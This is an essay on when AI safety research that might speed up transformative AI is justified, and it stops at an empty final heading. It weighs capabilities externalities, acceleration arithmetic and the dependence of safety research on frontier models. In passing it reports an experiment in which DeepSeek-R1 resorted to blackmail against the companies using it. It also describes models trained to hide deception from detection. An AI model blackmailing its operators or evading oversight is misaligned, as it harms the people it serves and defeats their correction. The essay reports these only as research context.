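# When research that may accelerate transformative AI is justified by risk reduction

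## What does it mean to accelerate transformative AI, and why avoid it?

Some research that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer also makes it more capable. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train language models to be more honest, so that they invent fewer facts, admit when they are unsure and flatter their users less. That helps safety, because people can only oversee a system whose reports they can believe. But businesses also pay more for a model they can rely on, which gives the company that sells it more money to train the next one. The honesty method may therefore bring very powerful AI closer before anyone knows how to control it. Many people who worry about a catastrophe from AI follow the rule of thumb that those who want to reduce the risk should not do research that speeds AI up, but they disagree about when a project deserves an exception.

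Transformative AI is AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. Definitions vary slightly. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, sets the threshold at AI that could replace a human in every job that can be done remotely, including AI research. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which covers roughly the same systems. In 2026, employees of the main Western AI companies signed a statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that work.

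Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and its largest part, alignment research, tries to make systems pursue what people intend. Acceleration means making transformative AI arrive sooner. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker count anything that speeds up AI development as acceleration, and they focus on acceleration that is a by-product of alignment work.

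*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of improving a safety measure. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. If two researchers raise a model's score on the same safety test by the same amount, but only the second also raises its general capabilities, then only the second has produced an externality.

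Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example that closely fits the honesty case. They say truthfulness can consist of accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). A method that makes a model more truthful by making it more accurate is plainly capabilities research, whatever its author calls it, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They also recognize that a more capable model can avoid some failures a weaker one would make, so they do not treat capability as bad in itself. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* says that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but may also become better at deceiving people.

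### How one piece of work speeds up AI

Research accelerates transformative AI most directly by removing technical bottlenecks, which lets everyone who learns of the results move faster. A respondent to a 2023 survey, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, thought the largest category of such work was making it cheaper to train large models with an understanding of the world, through better architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) or better hardware. Hobbhahn and Räuker add more modest discoveries, such as how to set up a cluster of processors efficiently. A safety team that trains large models will run into such problems and solve some of them before others do.

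Work can also speed up AI by bringing in money. If the honesty method turns an unreliable product into a profitable one, investors will pay for larger training runs, even if the method has no technical value to anyone else. The money will also attract competitors. Another respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey objected to showing off exciting capabilities and to making AI companies look profitable, because both draw new people and companies into the field.

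Showing that something is possible can also accelerate AI, because other teams then know that the result is there to be found. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, 2022) therefore advises researchers not to announce that something can be done, even if they keep the method secret. Soares and Bensinger both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Hobbhahn and Räuker cite an estimate by EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper. Nobody measured this, and EleutherAI had an interest in the figure because it made the group's own release look nearly harmless, but the mechanism is believable.

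Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, illustrates several of these channels. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, a small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Labs then began training models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable. The essay claims that the delay drastically slowed progress, but it gives no estimate of the time gained, and a commenter asked what reason there was to believe the claim.

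In each case, the counterfactual effect is what counts, meaning the difference between what happens if someone does the work and what would have happened without it. If three other groups had been about to publish the honesty method, the researcher would have brought it forward by only weeks or months. The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, is largely about what would have happened without that work.

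The Conjecture essay argues that even small advances matter because early gains compound. Critics replied that an early gain saves no more time than a late one if capability *C* grows exponentially, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*. They are right about that model. A discovery that doubles *C* overnight brings every later threshold forward by one doubling time, ln 2/*k*, whenever the discovery comes, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. The essay's claim would hold if growth were faster than exponential. For example, if better AI sped up AI research enough that d*C*/d*t* were proportional to *C*², the same proportional gain would save more time the earlier it came. One commenter raised that possibility without working it out, and the essay's defenders replied that they had meant their curve only as an illustration.

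### The argument for not shortening the time

The case for the rule of thumb begins with the claim that safety lags behind capability. For 2021, Hobbhahn and Räuker found 533 papers under a set of safety keywords, against at least 35,000 on machine learning and AI in general, or roughly one in a hundred. They admit the method is crude, and a count of papers is a poor measure of progress anyway. A more telling sign is that nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent even everyday faults like sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as the 2026 essay *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* observes.

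Safety research needs time to catch up, even if AI does the research itself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity) grants that automated alignment research would help a great deal, but argues that it still matters how much time the AIs have. If each generation of AI must be made safe before developers build the next, a shorter interval between generations leaves less time for that work.

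Lost time is also hard to make up later. Soares and Bensinger accept that some alignment work has to wait until AGI exists, but they expect humanity to have a few years at most after that, and some of the possible mistakes would be fatal, so people would need to know in advance which ones. For these reasons, someone who wants the safety work finished in time should not shorten the period available for it.

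Each step in the case against acceleration can be disputed. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to give up the benefits of earlier AI, and the Conjecture essay is addressed only to readers who put the chance above 10%. Delay also has downsides. Those Carlsmith lists include the benefits that people now alive would miss, the danger of ceding ground to authoritarian states, and "overhangs", which are stores of unused potential, such as idle computing power or untried methods, that somebody could later use all at once, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Carlsmith is mainly considering governments and companies holding back together. A single researcher who drops one project risks much less of this harm but also delays AI by much less.

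The reasoning goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which Nick Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves. By 2019, Bostrom had explicitly tied the policy to technologies that raise or lower existential risk, in wording quoted in the summary *Differential technological development*. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues remark that discussion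 of the policy had stayed within a limited community, and they examine when it is workable.

Oddly, the 2002 passage that introduced the policy also recommended developing superintelligence early. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence would help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Defenders of the rule of thumb can accept the second premise and still reject the conclusion, because humanity may be better or worse prepared when it faces those dangers.

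The rule is also stricter than the policy it grew from. Differential development concerns the balance between safety and capability, so it would seem to allow a project that adds a little to capability and a lot to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika take roughly this view. They ask researchers to improve the balance, and recommend avoiding externalities altogether as the more cautious option. Soares, in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), rejects the argument from proportions for most projects because alignment needs long stretches of serial work, whose steps must be done in order and can't be sped up by adding researchers. The question is still debated in 2026. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, suggest selectively improving the skills that models need for work on AI risk, while *Differential acceleration of alignment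 relevant capabilities* warns that the same skills may speed up AI research in general.

Soares and Bensinger stated the strong form of the rule in December 2022. They wrote that the world would ideally pause work that might bring AGI closer until it understood alignment better. They did not think that option was available, but they held that individual researchers and organisations could still lengthen the time before AGI by not shortening it, even if nobody else did the same. Soares gave three reasons. He doubted that current capabilities work was a likely path to solving alignment. Where it did help, he thought it helped with the parts of the problem that many people can work on in parallel, which were not the bottleneck. He also thought researchers could start looking for a better path without more capable systems, since their understanding already lagged far behind the systems they had.

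In the essay, Soares and Bensinger concede that capabilities work can help alignment, since a working AGI tomorrow would let researchers run experiments that are impossible today. But they think humanity would then die before it could use the results. They conclude that "Capabilities progress can be useful in various ways, while still being harmful on net." To answer their argument, one therefore has to show that a project helps safety by more than the lost time harms it, not merely that it helps. They also didn't want AI stopped for good, since MIRI's leadership believed that never building AGI would forfeit nearly all of the future's value.

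The Conjecture essay treats the rule as a default and argues that the case for any exception should be overwhelming, because money and prestige reward people for finding reasons to advance capabilities, and because any one group can go ahead without asking the rest. One critic, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, disputed the first reason, replying that social pressure and personal discomfort push alignment researchers away from capabilities work. Both may well be accurate descriptions of different workplaces. The second reason holds either way, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone if each group can act alone.

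### How far informed people agree

In 2023 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. It chose people it thought best informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and Benjamin Hilton published their answers anonymously with minor edits. Given the selection for variety and the low response, the answers show the range of disagreement but not how common each view was. The question was also about jobs, which bring training and influence as well as research results.

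Three of the eleven respondents came close to prohibiting capabilities work. One said "don't advance capabilities; and if you have to, make sure it's done in private". Another thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or release models openly, and a third called those who speed up progress in the name of safety extremely irresponsible. Two other respondents thought that people exaggerate the harm. One of them still considered faster progress bad, other things being equal, but thought one engineer's contribution was small and easy to outweigh. The other estimated that one more researcher would add a six-thousandth, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. That estimate holds only if all researchers contribute equally, and one of the first three respondents believed that a few top people account for much of the field's progress.

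The remaining six took various positions in between. One found weighty considerations on both sides and advised against confidence in any answer. Another thought some capabilities research was worth doing despite its downsides, but recommended scepticism by default. A third thought the label "capabilities" was a poor way to judge whether a project is good or bad, and preferred to ask what the work does and how its authors would use and disclose it.

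Whether a project deserves an exception depends on how much it adds to safety, how much sooner it would bring transformative AI, how widely its results would spread, and who employs the researcher. The rule of thumb gives little reason to avoid work on the honesty method if the method only stops a model from asserting what it does not believe, and a university group shares it with a few safety teams. But the rule is meant to prevent such work if the method makes models more accurate at lower cost and its inventor works for a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) that will build it into its next product.

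## How can the harm of acceleration be weighed against a safety gain?

Judging a project like the honesty method requires comparing the safety it adds with the time it takes away. In the simplest model, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the world's total safety progress, *S*, to its total capabilities progress, *K*. Transformative AI goes well if *S*/*K* is above some unknown threshold, so anything that raises the ratio makes a good outcome more likely.

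A project that adds *s* to safety and *k* to capabilities raises the world's ratio of safety to capabilities, *S*/*K*, if (*S* + *s*)/(*K* + *k*) > *S*/*K*. Multiplying out gives *Ks* > *Sk*, or *s*/*k* > *S*/*K*. So a project can add to capabilities and still be worth doing if its own ratio of safety to capabilities is higher than the world's.

Suppose the world devotes 3% of its AI research to safety and 97% to capabilities, so *S*/*K* is about 0.03. A project that is half safety and half capabilities has a ratio of 1 and passes easily. If the world has done 100 units of research and the project adds one more, *S*/*K* rises from 3/97 to 3.5/97.5, an increase of about 16%.

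This test is suspiciously easy to pass. A project that was 95% capabilities and 5% safety would also pass, and so would an AI company that spent 5% of its research budget on safety. Even if the model is right, there are exceptions, because a project's budget can be a poor guide to its effects. Someone who found a new route to self-improving AI might add far more to *K* than most projects with the same budget.

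The bigger problem is that the ratio leaves out time. If everyone did the same research in half the time, *S*/*K* would be the same at every stage and the model would give the same chance of success. But legislatures would still need months or years to pass a law, and the public would have half as long to decide what it wanted from them.

In the example, suppose the world does 3 units of safety research and 97 of capabilities research each month. A project that adds 97 units of capabilities brings transformative AI a month closer, so the world loses that month's 3 units of safety research. If that were the only loss, the project would have to add more than 3 units of safety, which is the ratio test again. But the world also loses a month of lawmaking, public debate and institution-building. If those are together worth nine times the month's safety research, the project has to add more than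 30 units of safety, and the bar for *s*/*k* rises from 0.03 to 0.31. The half-and-half project still passes, but one that is 80% capabilities now fails.

The safety gain needed to justify acceleration is even larger if the world will take safety more seriously later. If safety's share of research rises to 30% as the danger becomes obvious, losing a month then would mean losing ten times as much safety research as losing a month today. And if the safety problem is hard enough, even a hundred safety researchers for every capabilities researcher might not finish in time.

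### An estimate for safety research as a whole

Critics of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the Conjecture essay, asked its defenders for numbers. One of them pointed out that the "small" early advance in the essay's graph was equal to between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe. Another offered an estimate made of three factors:

- *A* is the number of researchers who work on existential safety (preventing catastrophes that could end humanity) divided by the total number of AI researchers. The guess was 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
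- *B* is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities when choosing safety projects, as a fraction of how much they would speed them up by working on capabilities directly. The guess was 10%.
- *C* is the harm of accelerating capabilities by a month divided by the good of accelerating safety research by a month. The guess was 10, which the critic considered conservative.

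A month of work by all safety researchers advances safety research by one month. The same work on capabilities would advance capabilities by *A* months. Safety research also advances capabilities as a side effect, by a fraction *B* of that amount, or *A* × *B* months. If each month of capabilities progress does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the harm as a share of the benefit is *A* × *B* × *C*. With *A* at 0.1, *B* at 10% and *C* at 10, a month of safety research brings transformative AI about seven hours closer, which does as much harm as losing three days of safety research. Overall, acceleration cancels between 1% and 10% of the value of safety work.

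| *A* | *B* | *C* | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

Safety research does more harm than good once the product exceeds 100%. Changing *A* alone can't push it that high, because if the other two guesses stayed the same, everyone in AI would have to be a safety researcher. People disagree most about *B*. The critic's impression was that many in the safety community would put it near 100%, and nearer 1,000% for good alignment work, at which point externalities become a major consideration in choosing projects.

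A related argument supports a low *B*. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would probably speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more people to capabilities research might speed it up by only 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so their effect would probably be smaller. If *B* is 10%, the 3% becomes 0.3%, which over ten years would bring transformative AI forward by eleven days.

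Others replied that safety researchers have some of the most valuable ideas in the field, such as training on human feedback, and that interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) might inspire better architectures. The other side answered that clever ideas have mattered much less than spending more on larger models. On this view, safety-minded people accelerated AI most when OpenAI trained GPT-3, which was a deliberate capabilities advance.

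Both sides could be right, because *B* is an average. If 99 projects in 100 have no effect on capabilities and the other one speeds them up ten times as much as full-time capabilities work would, *B* is still 10%. Researchers could then avoid the harm by dropping that one project. A low average is a good reason not to worry about safety research in general, but it is little help in judging whether a particular project is the exception.

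Avoiding whole topics also means losing useful safety research. The critic guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times worse than cutting back a little on everything. This is plausible because the first work on a neglected topic is usually the most useful. Giving up that much to avoid a harm 1% to 10% as large as the benefit would not be worthwhile.

### Breaking even on one project

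If *C* is 10, a project that brings transformative AI forward by a month has to move safety research forward by more than ten months. Few projects have effects that large, so it is easier to consider one researcher's year of work. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 100,000 AI researchers in all, who contribute equally within their fields. A year of one person's safety work moves safety research forward by a thousandth of a year, or almost nine hours, and breaks even if it brings transformative AI 53 minutes closer. A year of one person's capabilities work brings it about five minutes closer. To do net harm, the safety researcher would have to accelerate AI more than ten times as much as a full-time capabilities researcher.

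That is a generous margin for ordinary projects, but it would shrink if *C* were larger. *C* depends on how much else is making the world safer and needs time, such as legislation, and on whether extra researchers can make up for a lost month. If Soares is right that alignment is mostly serial work, they can't, and *C* could be far above 10. The critic disagreed and said Soares had offered no real evidence for this claim. Head counts have become a worse measure of *A* now that AI systems do much of the research. The share of computing power and AI labour that goes to safety would be more informative.

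### Why a month may be worth more later

*C* also changes over time. The critic thought it was once much lower than 10, because people years ago were doing little useful preparation, so a delay would have helped less. The critic expected *C* to rise as the world began to respond to AI.

A month may be worth more for safety research shortly before transformative AI arrives than years earlier. More people work on a danger once they can see it, and by then they can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones and use better AI to help them. In the same 2023 debate, one participant guessed that most of the safety community's work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe.

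The participant also guessed that making AI look a year better now would bring transformative AI forward by only half a year. Investors need time to raise their spending, chips have to improve, and new people have to be trained and build products. Impressive AI speeds all this up, but by less than a year. So the world would lose a year now and regain half a year later, when progress would be slower than it would otherwise have been. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the loss and the gain cancel out.

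More generally, if a fraction *f* of the original advance remains when transformative AI arrives, the later years have to be worth 1/(1 − *f*) times as much as the present ones. That is twice as much when *f* is 50% and ten times when it is 90%. The participant still concluded that faster progress was beneficial until around GPT-3 but probably harmful by 2023, and thought this conclusion was fairly likely to prove wrong in hindsight.

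This reasoning made acceleration look less harmful in 2023, but makes it look more harmful if transformative AI is now close. If only a year or two is left, the slower processes have little time to hold progress back, so *f* is near 1. The months the world loses are also the late, valuable ones.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, places the most valuable period after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it fully. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, while researchers study the real system for the first time, then fast for about a year, and then slower as the easier problems run out. In several of his scenarios, it is best to hurry to that point and then pause. But his calculation assumes that one decision-maker controls both the speed of development and the pause. A researcher who helps developers reach that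 point sooner usually has no say in whether they pause, and if competing companies refuse to, the world gets the acceleration without the benefit meant to justify it.

### How much happens in a month in 2026

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The faster rate raises monthly growth from about a tenth to about a fifth, enough to take the horizon from 27 hours to 33 in a month and to increase it about tenfold in a year.

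A discovery of a given size therefore saves less time than it used to. One that lengthened the horizon by 10% would have put the field about a month ahead at the old rate, but puts it only two weeks ahead now, because other researchers would make the same progress sooner anyway. But safety researchers also have only about half as long to study models at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them, so losing those two weeks matters more to them.

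The trend in time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A doubling is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on a general capabilities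 index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real research is that much messier than the benchmark, transformative AI may be further off than the trend suggests, and the current months may not be among the late ones before it arrives.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence from inside a frontier lab on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly found that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate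 other developers.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He thought they were weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. The first conclusion alone makes each remaining month more valuable.

### When a safety gain leads to earlier release

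The arithmetic so far counts all the safety a project produces. Some of that may be lost, because people may release a safer system sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models this effect for superintelligence. Suppose humanity faces a yearly risk *λ* of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, and a successful launch would end that risk. Suppose also that the launch itself has a probability *r* of causing extinction, and that safety research reduces *r* by a proportion *δ* each year.

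If the launch risk *r* falls by a fraction *δ* each year, waiting a year lowers it by *δr*. Waiting also exposes humanity to another year of the other dangers, which have an annual risk of *λ*. This lowers the chance of a successful launch by *λ*(1 − *r*), since the launch would have succeeded only with probability 1 − *r*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *δr* is larger than *λ*(1 − *r*), so the best time to launch is when *r* = *λ*/(*λ* + *δ*). If *δ* is 10% and *λ* is 0.1%, that happens when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

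A government that fears destruction in a war may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it estimates the danger to itself at 1% a year, then under the same formula it should launch transformative AI once the risk of launching falls to 9%. Suppose that risk is currently 20%, and researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 12%. The government still launches at 9%, but five years sooner, so the technique brings the launch forward without making it safer.

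If the technique cuts the risk to 5%, the government launches at once, at five times the risk that would be best for humanity. The essay concludes that publishing a safety technique can therefore increase existential risk. But without the technique, the government would have waited eight years and then launched at a 9% risk, so publishing does harm only if something better would have happened in those eight years, such as a treaty, or a more careful group reducing the risk to 1% and launching first.

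Companies have a commercial version of the same incentive. Nobody will buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injures people, so research that prevents the injuries brings the robot to market sooner. If small failures have the same causes as catastrophic ones, the research also makes a catastrophe less likely, and some of that benefit remains despite the earlier release. But a system might behave well until it becomes capable enough to do serious damage. In that case, fixing its everyday faults could make it profitable and its owners overconfident without making the serious damage less likely. The honesty method would be worth more if it also stopped deliberate deception than if it only stopped a model from inventing references.

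### What delay costs

A month of delay also does harm if transformative AI would have saved lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. On that assumption, a project that brings it forward by a month would save about five million people if all goes well.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, so people now alive should accept any risk up to 97%. If superintelligence gave them only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

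These limits are so high because the only alternative considered is never launching. When people can launch later, they should accept much less risk, and in most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is at most a few years. The formula for launch risk shows roughly how the answer depends on what people are trying to prevent. The table shows the case where safety research reduces the launch risk by 10% a year.

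| What one is trying to prevent | Yearly rate | Launch risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths of people now alive, at today's rate | 0.8% | 7% |
| Deaths of people now alive, at Bostrom's assumed rate | 2.5% | 20% |

The last two rows differ because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate. If people have an average of 40 years left, this means one person in 40 dies each year, or 200 million out of 8 billion. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year. The assumption therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is, which matters because he mostly recommends short delays. The table also leaves out several factors he later includes. Discounting the future and aversion to risk mostly favour waiting longer, while the prospect of a much better life afterwards favours going sooner.

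At today's death rate, about one person in 1,500 dies during a month's delay. Even someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 1,500. If launching the AI carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, a month's delay lowers it by more than twice that amount. On these terms, acceleration looks good if the risk is already low or if extra time would hardly reduce it.

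Most people who follow the rule of thumb also care about future generations, and for them the first row fits better. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set this perspective aside and that a full answer would have to include it. *Full speed ahead*, an essay on Olle Häggström's blog, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A defender could answer that governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. Even among people now alive, the best date varies. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a five-year delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old probably will, and so has more to gain from waiting until the risk is lower.

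## Does safety research need more capable AI?

The calculations so far have treated acceleration as a harm that a safety gain must outweigh. Some people argue that making AI more capable is a way to make it safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that talking about safety and capabilities separately is "a false dichotomy", and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress to rise, so he was not endorsing all capabilities work.

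The claim that safety research needs more capable AI comes in three versions. Some dangers, such as deliberate deception, may appear only in capable models. Some safety methods may work only with capable models. And advancing AI now may use up an overhang that would otherwise cause a sudden jump in capabilities later.

### Dangers and methods that need capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the best case for the claims about dangers and methods. Anthropic expected that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that researchers would struggle to make progress on them without such systems. Large models also differ in kind from small ones, so results from small models may not carry over. And if future models are very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on large models would produce convincing evidence of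 the danger. Researchers can use a small model to test whether the honesty method prevents invented references, but to test whether it prevents deliberate lying, they need a model capable of deliberate lying.

Kaj Sotala came to a similar view in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn't discussed more* (2022). He had given up research on AI strategy because his conclusions depended on what AGI would look like, which nobody knew. He thought language models had already taught researchers something. When InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, lacked the information to answer a question, it made up a plausible answer. This gave researchers a crude form of deception to study and gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fix it. One critic answered that most capabilities research reveals only whether a design did better or worse than expected, like running a new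 engine with no sensors inside. A defender replied that the engine has to be built before anyone can put sensors in it.

Anthropic gives two examples of safety methods that need capable models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. In debate, models argue against each other to help a person judge a hard question. A model too weak to find the flaw in an argument is no use for either method, or for doing safety research. One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey thought, without high confidence, that this kind of work was worth pursuing despite its ties to capabilities, because a complete solution would need it.

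Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also didn't want the most safety-conscious researchers to work only on systems far behind the frontier.

### What published safety research needed

A 2026 analysis examined how much safety research has depended on frontier models. It covered papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, and an AI model scored 477 of them on whether their main result required frontier capabilities or access.

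| What the main result needed | All 477 works | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64% | 45% |
| Stronger models helped but weren't necessary | 33% | 48% |
| A frontier model | 3% | 7% |

Capable models often helped safety research, especially influential work, but researchers rarely needed the newest ones. For example, a well-known 2025 experiment tested whether AI agents would turn against the companies using them. It included frontier models, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

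The answer also varies by field. All 43 works on theory and 87% of those on interpretability needed no model or only older ones. Stronger models helped with most of the work on evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Work on control and monitoring, which tries to keep an untrustworthy model from doing harm, needed a frontier model most often, but still in only 9% of cases. It makes sense that this field had the highest share, since a weak model can do little to resist control.

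The scores are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed with only five, though the other five differed by just one level and none of those disagreements involved the frontier category. The collection also leaves out unpublished work inside frontier labs, which probably depends most on the newest models.

A bigger limitation is that which models count as "behind the frontier" changes over time. Llama 2, which counted as ordinary in 2024, would have led the field in 2019. Before 2023, 88% of the works needed no model or only an older one. That share fell to 61% in 2023, after capable chat models arrived, and has hardly changed since. Earlier capabilities progress therefore helped later safety research. But researchers have found plenty to do with existing models, and most of them could keep working if frontier models stopped improving for a while. The record can't show whether studying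 future dangers will require future models, because nobody could have published experiments on systems that didn't exist.

### Work that takes time however many people do it

Soares objects that capable models mostly help with parallel work, such as observing an AI's behaviour, which a thousand people can do at the same time. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is serial work, because each idea builds on the last. A field may even have to wait for a new generation of researchers to replace a subtly bad way of seeing the problem.

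A 2022 note on differential technological development gives an example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve them. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so alignment fails even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of shared work.

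The example is less decisive if nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Losing two years would not affect the serial work if AGI were 40 years away, and the work would fail anyway if AGI were 20 years away. The lost years matter only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, the chance of that would be 4%, and a large gain in parallel work might be worth that risk. Soares meant the numbers only as a simplification. The main disagreement is over how much of alignment is serial, and his evidence on this is mostly the history of mathematics and physics.

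His argument allows some research that might speed up AI. He is more favourable to theoretical work on the nature of minds and optimisation, even though it could advance capabilities, because its contribution to alignment is much more serial. He still wants researchers to keep any large advance private.

Another respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey gave an example in which AGI speeds up the research. A problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it, but humanity has only 5 years after inventing AGI before someone destroys the world. If progress is steady, researchers can solve half the problem in those 5 years. The other half takes 10 years without AGI, so they have to start at least 10 years before AGI arrives. If AGI is 12 years away and they start now, they finish in time. If someone brings AGI forward by 3 years, they have solved only 9/20 + 5/10, or 95%, of the problem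 when the 5 years end.

In this example, a year before AGI is worth half as much as a year after it. Acceleration would be worthwhile if each year lost before AGI added more than six months after it. Getting AGI sooner doesn't add any time by itself, because the 5 years after AGI only start earlier.

The example looks much worse if AGI is only two years away. Researchers would solve a tenth of the problem before AGI arrived and half of it afterwards. To finish in time, they would need AGI to cut the whole job from 20 years to about five and a half, rather than to 10. So the closer AGI is, the more it matters how much AI can speed up serial research.

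### Leaving safety to the last stage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "endgame safety" for work that people can do only when powerful AGI exists or is about to. For instance, nobody can check AGI's source code for bugs before AGI exists. Byrnes agrees that this work is essential, but sees no reason to hurry towards the last stage, because it will come anyway. Bringing it forward by some years is like having every safety researcher hibernate for those years and then go back to work.

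He also thinks the last stage will be a bad time to start. Ten times as many researchers won't work ten times as fast, particularly if most of them need training. Complicated safety tools take time to build and test. Less careful developers may be close behind, so nobody will feel able to wait. Developers may also detect a problem without solving it. If they catch a model deceiving people, they might train away the visible signs and leave it better at avoiding detection. If the solution is to start again with a different kind of AI, it will probably be too late to do so.

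A critic objected that hardly anyone holds the simple view Byrnes was attacking. Sotala, for example, had argued that capabilities research now would make the last stage longer. Byrnes agreed that this argument was more sensible but still rejected it. He thought the world already had enough hardware for AGI and lacked only the right algorithms, so more capabilities research would bring the last stage closer without making it longer.

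### Does advancing now prevent a jump later?

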